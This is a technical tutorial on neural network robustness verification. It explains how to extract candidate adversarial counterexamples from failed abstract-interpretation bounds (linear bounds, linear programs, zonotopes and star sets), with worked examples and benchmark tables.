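# Finding counterexample candidates from abstract-interpretation bounds after a robustness certificate fails

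## What a failed robustness certificate does and does not show

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about everything a neural network can output on a given set of inputs. The most studied statement is local robustness, meaning that a classifier assigns the same class to an image and to every slightly altered copy of it. Interest in such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small and often invisible change that makes the network pick the wrong class. A robustness certificate is a proof that no such input exists near a given image.

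Many verifiers look for the proof by abstract interpretation. They compute an enclosure (also called an over-approximation), a set containing every output the network can produce on the altered images and usually some outputs it cannot. If the whole enclosure lies on the side of the correct class, the verifier certifies the image. If part of it lies on the wrong side, the certificate fails, but the failure alone does not show whether the network misclassifies an altered image or the enclosure is just too loose.

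### The property and its margin

The L-infinity ball around an image x0 is the set of all inputs x with |x_k − x0_k| ≤ ε for every pixel k, where ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. This ball is a box centred at x0. The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. For each competing class, the margin m(x) is the correct class's score at x minus the competitor's. The network is locally robust at x0 if every margin is positive over the whole ball, which for ten classes means nine margins. An input x in the ball violates this property if m(x) ≤ 0 for at least one competing class, so a tie counts as a violation.

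Verification then becomes a minimisation problem of finding the smallest margin anywhere in the ball and checking that it is above zero (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*). Solving this exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (units that output max(0, z) for an input z), meaning that no known method stays fast as networks grow. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that the exact solver Reluplex can need several hours to find the closest adversarial example for a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Trying every input is also impractical, since brightening 84 pixels of a handwritten digit by varying amounts gives more than 10^1154 images.

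In practice, people bound the smallest margin from above and below. Running the network on any input in the ball gives an upper bound, and attacks search for inputs that lower it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly uses the network's gradient to move the input toward a smaller margin, and returns the input to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A PGD run that finds no violation does not prove robustness, because it may have missed a violating input. Abstract interpretation gives a lower bound on the smallest margin.

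### Pushing a set of inputs through the network

Abstract interpretation is an older framework for analysing computer programs. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits that system with the first such use. The analysis starts from a shape that contains the whole ball. For each layer of the network, an abstract transformer takes a shape containing every possible input to that layer and returns a shape containing every possible output. Chaining the transformers gives a final shape that contains every score vector the network can produce on the ball. The family of shapes is called the abstract domain, and the choice of domain determines how much of the final shape consists of score vectors the network cannot produce on the ball.

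Intervals are the simplest domain, with one lower and one upper bound per neuron. They can lose precision even in affine layers, which only compute weighted sums plus a constant. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example network with two pixels x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, whose first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Interval arithmetic correctly gives the range [−2, 2] for both results but loses the connection between them. The sum reaches 2 only when both pixels equal 1, and then the difference is 0, yet the box of intervals also contains the pair (2, 2). If a later layer added the two results, the true total would be 2·x1, which never exceeds 2, but the intervals would allow 4.

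A zonotope keeps track of how neurons are related by describing each one as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms that all neurons share. Each noise term lies between −1 and 1. A weighted sum of these expressions has the same form, so an affine layer adds no error. In the example, the noise terms can be the two pixels, and adding x1 + x2 to x1 − x2 gives exactly 2·x1.

Linear bounds get the same result another way. Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly domain gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound, each a linear expression in earlier neurons. For an affine layer, both bounds are the layer's own formula, so again no precision is lost. To bound a quantity in a later layer, the verifier substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the input pixels remain. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN carries bounds back to the input in much the same way and also covers activation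 functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Both methods produce a linear function w·x + b that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. These methods are still current. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) times DeepPoly in several tools, including auto_LiRPA and GPUPoly.

### Where the error comes from: the unstable ReLU

If affine layers are exact, the looseness of zonotopes and linear bounds on a ReLU network has to come from the ReLUs, and only from some of them. Suppose the analysis has shown that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the unit passes z on unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. Both cases are linear and need no approximation. The remaining case, l < 0 < u, is an unstable ReLU, whose graph has a kink inside the range. No single line follows it, so the verifier traps the graph between two lines:

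αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line passes through the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU meets it at both ends of the range and lies below it in between. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. It is never above the ReLU, because αz is at most 0 for negative z and at most z for positive z. In the example network, both first-layer ReLUs have inputs in [−2, 2], so the upper line is 0.5z + 1. At z = 0 that line has value 1, while the real unit outputs 0.

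A lower bound on the margin uses the lower line for neurons that increase the margin and the upper line for neurons that decrease it, so every unstable neuron can contribute some slack. The total slack at a given input is the relaxation error, which equals the true margin minus the bound at that input. Because this error varies across inputs, the inputs with the lowest bound may not be the ones with the lowest true margin.

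Any α in the range gives a valid bound, and methods differ in how they pick it. DeepPoly uses whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the lines, which is 0 if u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that zonotope methods must give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, and that DeepPoly and CROWN do better because they lift this restriction.

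A star set is a zonotope whose noise terms must also satisfy a list of linear constraints, so it need not be symmetric and can fit more tightly around the ReLU's kink. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give an over-approximate and an exact version of the analysis in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. The exact version avoids approximation by splitting the set in two at an unstable ReLU and following both halves, but *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes it as often infeasible for very large networks.

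### What the sign of the bound proves

Since the enclosure contains every real output, the lowest margin in it is a lower bound on the margins the network can produce. If this bound is positive, the real margin is positive throughout the ball, so the network is robust there. This guarantee holds for the network in exact arithmetic, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that it can fail for the network as deployed. If the bound is negative, no conclusion follows, as Xu and colleagues state. For example, a bound of −0.3 is consistent with a smallest real margin of either −0.3 or 5.

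A certificate can fail on a robust network just because of how the verifier computes the margin, as an example network from Singh and colleagues shows. Its first class scores g + h + 1 and its second class scores h, where g and h are outputs of the last ReLUs. The analysis puts the first score in [1, 5.5] and the second in [0, 2]. Subtracting one range from the other puts the margin in [−1, 5.5], so the certificate fails. But h appears in both scores and cancels, so the margin is g + 1, which is at least 1 because g cannot be negative. If the verifier forms the difference before substituting back to the input, with the same network, ball and treatment of the ReLUs, it puts the margin in [1, 4] and proves robustness.

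More precise domains can also include outputs that the network cannot produce. In Gehr and colleagues' worked zonotope example, one output comes directly from a ReLU and so cannot be negative, but the final zonotope contains points where it is negative.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones with tighter bounds. Except for exact star analysis, the methods above are sound and incomplete. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a solver may return "violated" merely because its over-approximated set extends outside the allowed region. The property may still be true in that case, so "violated" from an incomplete verifier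 is best read as "unknown".

Tighter linear bounds on each ReLU will not eliminate such failures. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound that any method can reach by relaxing one activation at a time. It improved only slightly on existing bounds and did not close most of the gap to PGD's results.

### False alarms and spurious candidates

When a robustness certificate fails, the bound is zero or negative somewhere in the ball, and one can use the bounds to derive a concrete input where this happens. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) does this in closed form for linear bounds. The input is a candidate counterexample because it violates the property in the enclosure but has not yet been run through the network. If it lies inside the ball and the network itself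 violates the property there, it is a confirmed counterexample, which for a robustness property is an adversarial example. If the network satisfies the property there, the candidate is spurious.

A false alarm is a failed certificate for a property that is true, so the term describes the whole ball, whereas "spurious" describes one point in it. Three small networks illustrate the difference. Each has a single input x between −1 and 1, with x0 = 0, and a margin of the form |x − t| + c, where two ReLUs compute |x − t| as max(0, x − t) + max(0, t − x). DeepPoly's choice of slopes gives the first ReLU the lower bound 0 and the second the lower bound t − x, so the lower bound on the margin is t − x + c. In all three networks this bound is lowest at x = 1, which serves as the candidate.

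| Margin | Bound at x = 1 | Real margin at x = 1 | Smallest real margin in the ball | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x − 0.5\| + 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Property true: a false alarm |
| \|x − 0.5\| − 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 (at x = 0.5) | Property false, candidate spurious |
| \|x − 0.9\| − 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 (at x = 0.9) | Property false, candidate confirmed |

All three certificates fail. The first two networks have the same candidate point, and both classify it correctly by a wide margin. One of them nevertheless has a violation at x = 0.5, so checking only the candidate would wrongly suggest that it is safe. How far the bound falls below zero doesn't help identify violations either, at least for these three networks. The bound closest to zero, −0.3, belongs to the network whose candidate is a real adversarial example.

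If the failure is a false alarm, every candidate must be spurious, because there is no violation to find. But finding spurious candidates, however many, does not show that the failure is a false alarm. One run of the network is normally enough to determine whether a candidate is spurious, whereas establishing a false alarm requires a proof over the entire ball, which the verifier has just failed to produce.

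The literature often does not distinguish a false alarm from a spurious candidate. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output plus 2.5 should never be negative. The first bound is −2.1 and the candidate is spurious, which the paper calls a false alarm. The problem is then split in two, and both halves also give negative bounds with spurious candidates. Among the four pieces of the next split, two pass with a bound of 0.4, one fails at −0.3 with another spurious candidate, and the last fails at −1.4 with a candidate that does violate the property. Since the property was false from the start, the first failure was not a false alarm in the stricter sense, even though its candidate was spurious.

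## Reading a candidate input from linear bounds

When a certificate based on a linear bound w·x + b fails, the obvious first candidate to run through the network is the input where the bound is lowest. Finding it takes one comparison per pixel.

### The closed form

Suppose each pixel x_k can range from l_k to u_k. The bound is a sum of terms w_k·x_k plus the constant b, and each pixel can move without restricting the others, so one can minimise each term separately. A term with positive w_k is smallest at x_k = l_k, and a term with negative w_k is smallest at x_k = u_k. If w_k = 0, the pixel has no effect on the bound and any value will do. Li, Song and Li pick the lower end in that case, which gives the rule

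x*_k = l_k if w_k ≥ 0, and x*_k = u_k if w_k < 0.

Let B be the bound's value at x*. The verifier compares B with zero, so B ≤ 0 when the certificate fails. On an L-infinity ball, the rule moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that lowers the bound. The formulas for balls of other shapes all follow from Hölder's inequality, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN*. Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, and ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w.

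| Ball around x0 | Candidate x* | Lowest value B |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity: no pixel changes by more than ε | Move every pixel by ε, down if w_k ≥ 0 and up if w_k < 0 | w·x0 + b − ε‖w‖₁ |
| L2: the change has Euclidean length at most ε | x0 − ε·w/‖w‖₂ | w·x0 + b − ε‖w‖₂ |
| L1: the absolute changes add up to at most ε | Move only the pixel whose w_k is largest in absolute value, by ε, against the sign of w_k | w·x0 + b − ε × (largest absolute value in w) |

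Image pixel values usually have to stay between 0 and 1. Restricting an L-infinity ball to that range leaves a box, so the rule still works with the new end points. For L2 and L1 balls, one can clip x* to the range. The clipped point stays in the ball because clipping only moves pixels toward x0, but it may no longer minimise the bound, and the bound may be positive there.

The margin for each competing class has its own w and b, so each yields its own candidate. If four of nine margins fail, the network can process the four candidates in one batch. Comparing all ten scores for each candidate makes sense because the network may misclassify an input derived for one competing class as another.

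Some tools return only the number B unless the user asks for more. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface of one such tool, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier built on CROWN. The verifier returns the coefficients w and b if the user sets the option return_linear_bounds. By default, it also refines the bounds by branch and bound for up to 360 seconds. Limiting it to one iteration turns off this refinement and leaves the plain CROWN bound, which is enough for a candidate.

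### What the network's output at the candidate reveals

Let e(x) = m(x) − (w·x + b) be the relaxation error at x. At x* the bracket equals B, so

m(x*) = B + e(x*).

The candidate is therefore a real counterexample exactly when e(x*) ≤ −B, meaning that the bound's error at x* is no larger than the amount by which the bound fails. For the three small networks in the previous section, the error at the candidate was 0.2 in the confirmed case and 1 in both spurious cases, which is more than their bounds failed by.

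Running the network on x* is useful even when the candidate is spurious, because the smallest margin in the ball lies between B and m(x*), an interval of width e(x*). Wang and colleagues therefore use m(x*) as an upper bound in branch and bound. If e(x*) is 0, the candidate attains the true minimum, which settles whether the property holds. If m(x*) is positive, the interval still contains zero, so the property could be true or false.

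The error e(x*) is also the exact sum of contributions from each unstable ReLU. When back-substitution replaces one of these ReLUs with a line, the expression's value at x* drops by the gap between the line and the ReLU, multiplied by the absolute value of that ReLU's coefficient.

An upper line's gap is largest at z = 0 and zero at the ends of the range, while a lower line's gap is zero at z = 0 and largest at one of the ends. Since x* is normally a corner of the box, first-layer neurons tend to be near the ends of their ranges at x*. Candidates should therefore be better when the upper lines cause the failure than when the lower lines do. This is only a rough guide, because neurons in later layers may be anywhere in their ranges at x*, but the next two examples fit it.

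### A candidate that reaches the true minimum

Take the two-pixel example again, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m(x) = c − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

for some constant c. Both ReLUs lower the margin, so the verifier replaces each with its upper line, which is 0.5z + 1 as before. The x2 terms cancel, leaving

m(x) ≥ c − 2 − x1.

Here w = (−1, 0). The rule sets x1 to its upper end because w1 is negative, and x2 to its lower end because w2 is zero, so the candidate is (1, −1) and B = c − 3. At the candidate, the ReLU inputs are 0 and 2, so the real margin is c − 2. The error is 1, all from the ReLU whose input is 0.

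With c = 2.5, the bound is −0.5 but the margin at the candidate is 0.5, so the candidate is spurious. The network is robust. If both ReLUs are active, their outputs add up to 2·x1, and if only one is active, its output is at most 2, so the margin never falls below c − 2 = 0.5. With c = 1.5, the bound is −1.5 and the margin at the candidate is −0.5, which confirms a violation.

The certificate fails for every c up to 3, but a violation exists only for c up to 2, so the failures for c above 2 are false alarms. Tuning the lower slopes cannot remove them because the bound does not use any lower lines. Checking the candidate gives the right verdict for every c because the candidate always attains the true minimum here, but showing this took a separate argument about the two ReLUs. Without that argument, the bound and the candidate could not have settled the case c = 2.5.

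### A candidate at the wrong end of the range

The candidate can also miss a violation that is easy to find. Let x be a single input between −1 and 2, with margin

m(x) = −0.5 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which equals |x| − 0.5. The property is false, since m(0) = −0.5. Both ReLUs raise the margin, so this time the verifier uses lower lines. DeepPoly's rule gives ReLU(x) the slope 1 and ReLU(−x) the slope 0, and the bound becomes x − 0.5. Its minimum is −1.5, at x = −1.

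The real margin at x = −1 is 0.5, so the candidate is spurious. The error is 2, and each ReLU contributes 1. All the violations lie between −0.5 and 0.5, in the interior of the range, but a linear bound with nonzero w always has its minimum at an endpoint.

Still, the candidate is a useful starting point. The real margin falls as x increases from −1, and a single gradient descent step of length 0.75 reaches a real violation at x = −0.25, where the margin is −0.25.

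A tighter bound does not always give a better candidate. If both lower slopes are equal, the x terms cancel and the bound becomes the constant −0.5. This is the true minimum, so no linear bound could be tighter. But because w = 0, every input minimises the bound, and the bound does not help locate a candidate. The rule for zero coefficients selects x = −1, the same spurious candidate as before.

### Getting a candidate from a linear program

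A linear program (LP) minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and it offers another way to get a candidate from the same relaxation. Its variables are the input pixels and the values before and after every ReLU. Its constraints include the pixel ranges and the exact equations of the affine layers and stable ReLUs. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output y, the constraints are

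y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The solver minimises the margin and returns a value for every variable. The pixel values form the candidate. The other values describe the relaxed network's behaviour at that input, which can differ from the real network's.

A linear bound uses one lower line per ReLU, whereas the LP keeps both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Even so, Wang and colleagues prove that a linear bound with the best possible slopes equals the LP's minimum if the ranges of the hidden neurons stay fixed. Xu and colleagues show that tuning the slopes can give a tighter bound than the LP, because it can also tighten the hidden neurons' ranges, which must stay fixed in the LP.

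The LP and the tuned linear bound can still give quite different candidates. In the last example, the LP's constraints force the two outputs to add up to at least |x|, so its only minimiser is x = 0, the worst real violation. The tuned linear bound reaches the same value of −0.5 but does not determine x. By LP duality, the LP's input always minimises the best linear bound. When several inputs tie, the LP returns one that is consistent with the relaxed ReLUs, while the closed form returns one by convention.

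A slightly larger network shows the same effect. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) use it as a running example in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. It has inputs x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3] and computes

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2),

output = −2·ReLU(4h1 − 2h2) + ReLU(2h1 + h2).

The output should stay positive, and it is 6 at the centre of the box, (0, 1). Marzari and colleagues compute the exact minimum over the box with an integer programming solver and get −33. If we compute the hidden neurons' ranges with interval arithmetic and then substitute backwards, the bound uses only h2's lower line. The slope α of this line can be chosen freely, with the following results.

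| Method | Bound B | Candidate | Real output there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form, α = 0 | −42 | (2, 3) | −12 |
| Closed form, α = 1 | −66 | (2, −1) | −18 |
| Closed form, best slope (α = 7/88) | −40.7 | (2, t) for any t from −1 to 3 | between −33 and −12 |
| Linear program | −40.7 | (2, 1.5) | −33 |

All of these candidates are real violations, but a tighter bound doesn't necessarily lead to a worse one. The loosest bound, −66, leads to a lower real output than the much tighter −42. The best slope makes the coefficient of x2 zero, so the tightest linear bound leaves x2 undetermined. The LP sets x2 to 1.5, which happens to be the true minimiser.

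This does not hold for LPs in general. In the example with c = 2.5, the LP's minimum is also −0.5, and its candidate is spurious, like the closed form's. Based on the table, it seems worth keeping the candidates from every stage of slope tuning instead of only the last one. Each setting of the slopes gives a valid bound with its own w, and running a few dozen extra inputs through the network takes little compute.

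### Linear program, attack or closed form

Li, Song and Li compare three ways of getting a candidate inside a branch-and-bound verifier, and choose the closed form.

| Source of the candidate | Exactness | Cost | GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program over the relaxed constraints | Finds the exact minimum of the relaxed margin | High, with one solver call per subproblem | Poor, since LP solvers typically run on the CPU |
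| Attack such as PGD | Works on the real network, but can miss violations and proves nothing when it fails | Many gradient steps, often from several starting points | Good |
| Closed form | Minimises the linear bound, as a stand-in for the LP's minimum | Almost none once the bounds exist | Good, for many subproblems at once |

Solving LPs is slow enough to be a serious problem for branch and bound. Wang and colleagues list results for BaBSR, an LP-based verifier, which averaged 2,368 seconds and 1,021 branches per problem on a set of problems with small colour images, or roughly 2.3 seconds per branch. Their own GPU method, with the same splitting rule, averaged 226 seconds and about 510,000 branches, or less than half a millisecond per branch. The results come from different teams and probably different machines, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a gap of several thousand times.

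This objection is much weaker for someone with a single failed certificate. Solving one LP per failed margin may take only seconds on a network of that size, and the example above shows that the LP can find a deeper violation than the closed form does.

Li, Song and Li object that a failed attack doesn't provide an input that violates the property even in the enclosure, which their method needs to decide where to split next. This is slightly too strong, because the attack's final input may still have a negative bound, and computing w·x + b there would show this. More importantly, the objection hardly matters when looking for a real counterexample, because an attack lowers the real margin directly, while the LP and the closed form lower a substitute for it.

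Attacks take more computation than checking one point. For example, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) runs ten steps of PGD from each of 128 starting points, in parallel on a GPU. That is 1,280 gradient steps, whereas checking a closed-form candidate takes one run of the network.

Li, Song and Li describe the closed form as having zero overhead, since w is a by-product of computing the bound. However, their verifier DRG-BaB was slower than the baseline in 56% of cases on a set of easy handwritten-digit problems, most of which needed no splitting. They attribute this to the extra work of constructing the candidate and measuring the relaxation error there.

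The experiments also measure how well the candidate guides splitting, not how often it is a real counterexample. The main reason to use the closed form to find violations is therefore that it takes almost no computation. That seems enough to justify trying it first, but not relying on it alone.

### What verifiers do with these points

Some verifiers run this check during their search. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes one based on the branch-and-bound framework OVAL. For every subproblem, the verifier runs the network on the inputs that minimize the lower bounds, and it uses some of these inputs as starting points for a longer attack. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* builds on a modified version of OVAL's code.

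α,β-CROWN's use of x* is less clear. The algorithm Wang and colleagues published in 2021 keeps an upper bound for each subproblem, and they suggest evaluating the network at x* as one way to get it. The 2026 tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues emphasizes attacks more. The tool typically runs PGD from a large batch of starting points, then computes bounds without splitting, and starts branch and bound if those bounds are inconclusive. During branch and bound, it searches for counterexamples again in each subproblem, where the smaller region may make them easier to find.

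Li, Zhong and colleagues do not specify the method for this later search, though they name PGD as the source of upper bounds when α,β-CROWN works as an optimiser. DRG-BaB, a modification of α,β-CROWN, runs the network on the closed-form candidate before each split. Users of the standard tool who want to be sure x* is tested can compute it from the returned coefficients and run the network on it themselves.

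### Candidates from split subproblems

Most verifiers for image networks split on ReLUs, creating one subproblem for the inputs that make a chosen ReLU active and another for those that make it inactive. The closed form minimises over the whole ball, so it can return an input outside the subproblem. Xu and colleagues explain that plain bound propagation replaces the split ReLU with z or 0 but ignores the condition on the inputs that justifies the replacement. The method of Wang and colleagues adds a penalty to w for breaking the condition, which improves the bound, but the minimisation still covers the whole ball.

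A candidate outside its subproblem can still refute the original property. Consider the third network from the previous section, with margin |x − 0.9| − 0.2 for x between −1 and 1, and split on ReLU(x − 0.9). The subproblem in which this ReLU is inactive contains only inputs below 0.9. There, the other ReLU has the lower line 0.9 − x, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.7 − x, and the closed form returns x = 1. This input is outside the subproblem, but it is a counterexample because it is inside the original ball and its real margin is −0.1. It is therefore enough to check that a candidate lies in the original ball and violates the property.

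The identity m(x*) = B + e(x*) still holds for such a candidate, but e(x*) can be negative because the bound only has to be valid inside the subproblem. The value m(x*) is an upper bound on the smallest margin in the original ball, but not necessarily on the smallest margin in the subproblem.

De Palma and colleagues use a related comparison to discard subproblems. When B is greater than m(x*), they mark the subproblem as infeasible, meaning that no input satisfies all its split constraints. The comparison only proves that x* lies outside the subproblem, but the shortcut is harmless. If B is positive, the bound has already proved the property for that subproblem. If B is zero or negative, m(x*) is lower still, so x* is a real counterexample.

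Even when an LP includes the split constraints, its candidate may lie outside the subproblem. A split on a ReLU in the first hidden layer constrains the pixels directly, so the candidate satisfies it. A split on a ReLU in a later layer constrains only the relaxed value of that ReLU's input, and the real value at the same pixels may have the opposite sign.

Splitting the input box avoids the problem, because each subproblem is then a smaller box and the closed-form candidate stays within it. This works best with few inputs, since the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of pixels. The α,β-CROWN Team's *Clip and Verify* describes a compromise that turns the ReLU split constraints into linear inequalities on the pixels and uses them to shrink the box in closed form. α,β-CROWN added this method for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).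 Candidates from the smaller box have less room to fall outside the subproblem, but some still can, because a box rarely fits the region exactly.

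## Reading candidates and unsafe input regions from zonotopes and star sets

Zonotopes and star sets describe the input and output sets with the same variables. The variable values that give a point in the unsafe part of the output set therefore also give an input, which can serve as a candidate counterexample. The shared variables can also be used to rule out parts of the input ball where no violation is possible.

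### Input factors and error factors

Each pixel of the input box can be written as x_k = x0_k + ε·β_k, with one noise term, or factor, β_k between −1 and 1. As a zonotope passes through the network, the weights on these factors change, but the factors stay the same. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes the factors as coordinates of a high-dimensional cube, and the input and output sets as two shadows of that cube.

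The output zonotope also has factors with no counterpart in the input. Around each unstable ReLU the analysis draws a band between two parallel lines, and an error factor gives the position inside the band. An output vector then has the form

y = c + G_in·β_in + G_err·β_err,

where c is the centre, β_in holds the input factors, β_err holds the error factors, and the matrices G_in and G_err hold their weights.

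In the real network, the input fixes the position in every band, so β_in determines β_err, but the zonotope allows the error factors to take any values between −1 and 1. This causes spurious candidates, because the zonotope may reach the unsafe set only with error values that the network never produces at that input.

### The deepest point in the unsafe set

Suppose an output is unsafe when a·y ≤ b. For a competing class, a·y is the margin and b is 0. The lowest value of a·y in the zonotope is

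B = a·c − ‖a·G_in‖₁ − ‖a·G_err‖₁,

and the certificate fails if B ≤ b. To reach this value, each factor takes whichever end of its range lowers a·y, so β = −sign(a·G), where G contains the columns of both matrices. Koller and colleagues keep the input factors of this point, discard the error factors, and run the network on the resulting input. On a box, this is the corner rule from the previous section, applied to the linear bound that the zonotope implies.

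The paper omits the minus sign from this rule in both the equation and the pseudocode, and the 2026 revision does not correct it. Since the paper writes the unsafe set as a·y ≤ b, the printed formula gives the point furthest from that set. The paper's safety test subtracts the absolute values, as in the formula for B, and that requires the minus sign. The good experimental results below suggest that the mistake is only in the text, but an implementation based on the paper needs the minus sign.

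The error weights also bound the true value of a·y at the candidate. The true error factors there lie between −1 and 1, so a·y lies between B and B + 2‖a·G_err‖₁. If the upper end is at most b, the candidate is a real counterexample, at least in exact arithmetic.

### One network, two properties

Koller and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that has two inputs between −1/√2 and 1/√2 and computes

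y1 = ReLU((x1 − x2)/√2 + 1) and y2 = ReLU((x1 + x2)/√2).

In terms of the factors, x_k = β_k/√2. The first ReLU's input is 1 + (β1 − β2)/2, which is never negative, so this ReLU is stable. The second ReLU's input is (β1 + β2)/2, which ranges from −1 to 1, so this one needs an error factor β3. The output zonotope is

y1 = 1 + (β1 − β2)/2 and y2 = 1/4 + (β1 + β2)/4 + β3/4.

Let the unsafe set be y1 ≥ 3/2. The point deepest in this set has β1 = 1 and β2 = −1, which gives the input (0.71, −0.71) and y1 = 2. Because y1 contains no error factor, the real network also gives y1 = 2 at this input, so the candidate is a confirmed violation.

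Suppose instead that outputs with y2 ≤ −0.1 are unsafe. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the network has no unsafe outputs. But the zonotope contains y2 = −0.5, at β = (−1, −1, −1), so the certificate fails. At the corresponding input, the real y2 is 0, which requires β3 = 1. The candidate rule had set β3 to −1, the opposite end of the error factor's range.

### From unsafe outputs to a region of inputs

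The zonotope contains more information than a single candidate. Koller and colleagues prove that every input in the box that leads to an unsafe output satisfies

C·β_in ≤ d, with C = a·G_in and d = b − a·c + ‖a·G_err‖₁.

The proof takes any real violation and writes its output in terms of the factors. Since a·y ≤ b, moving everything except the input factors to the right gives

a·G_in·β_in ≤ b − a·c − a·G_err·β_err.

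The last term depends on the unknown error factors, but it can add at most ‖a·G_err‖₁ to the right-hand side. Replacing it with this maximum gives d. The constraint therefore keeps every real violation, so any input it removes is proven safe. It may also keep some safe inputs, because d uses the worst-case value of that term.

Subtracting ‖a·G_err‖₁ instead of adding it gives a stricter constraint, and every input that satisfies it is guaranteed to be a real violation. This inner region is often empty, but when it isn't, sampling from it yields as many counterexamples as needed.

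For the unsafe set y1 ≥ 3/2, the constraint is β1 − β2 ≥ 1. The points in the square of factors that satisfy it form a triangle with corners (0, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). Since y1 has no error factor, this triangle is exactly the set of unsafe inputs, and it covers one eighth of the square. The smallest box around it has β1 between 0 and 1 and β2 between −1 and 0, and covers a quarter of the square.

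If an unsafe set requires several conditions to hold together, each condition adds a row to the constraint. For robustness, each failed margin needs its own region, because intersecting the regions would discard inputs for which only one wrong class outscores the correct class.

### Repeating the refinement

A smaller input box usually gives a tighter enclosure, which can shrink the box further. For the property with y2 ≤ −0.1, the first constraint is β1 + β2 ≤ −0.4. Since neither factor can be below −1, neither can be above 0.6. Recomputing the zonotope on each new box gives the following sequence.

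| Enclosure | Largest allowed β1 and β2 | Lowest y2 in the zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| 6 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

The sixth enclosure stays above −0.1, which proves the property without splitting. Koller and colleagues show a similar case, where the unsafe part of the enclosure disappears after four iterations.

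Refinement can also get stuck. If the unsafe set is y2 ≤ −0.05, the upper limit on the factors settles near 0.77, and the enclosure still reaches the unsafe set. The same happens with a zonotope on the network with margin |x| − 0.5 from the previous section. Refinement shrinks the input range from [−1, 2] to [−1, 1.5] but no further, and the candidate stays at x = −1, where the network is correct. Splitting the range at its midpoint, 0.25, produces a counterexample, because the candidate for the left half is x = 0.25, where the real margin is −0.25.

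To save memory, Koller and colleagues store only the box around each region. Computing the exact box takes two linear programs per dimension, so they approximate it by bounding each factor with the others set to whichever ends of their ranges give the loosest bound. On 45 problems from acasxu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the exact boxes took 823.3 seconds per problem on average and the approximate ones took 1.0 second. The number of subproblems was nearly the same (277.0 with exact boxes and 277.6 with approximate ones).

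### How much refinement and candidates contribute

Koller and colleagues built the method into CORA, a verification toolbox, and tested it on eight benchmarks from the 2024 neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP). In each iteration, the tool encloses the outputs, checks a candidate counterexample if the proof fails, and splits and refines the input set. The table compares runs without and with refinement, and its averages cover only problems both versions solved.

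| Benchmark | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Average subproblems | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 138 → 138 | 47 → 47 | 1,611.2 → 651.5 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| collins-rul-cnn | 30 → 30 | 32 → 32 | 3.5 → 1.5 | 8.6 → 0.1 |
| cora | 18 → 18 | 54 → 128 | 3.5 → 1.0 | 4.9 → 0.1 |
| dist-shift | 63 → 63 | 8 → 8 | 64.8 → 6.4 | 0.6 → 0.2 |
| linearizenn | 59 → 59 | 1 → 1 | 38.0 → 31.5 | 0.4 → 0.7 |
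| metaroom | 90 → 90 | 3 → 7 | 18.8 → 18.5 | 7.6 → 1.1 |
| safenlp | 298 → 311 | 575 → 652 | 4,401.8 → 1,529.2 | 1.6 → 0.3 |
| tllverifybench | 15 → 15 | 17 → 17 | 117.6 → 110.8 | 18.7 → 36.1 |

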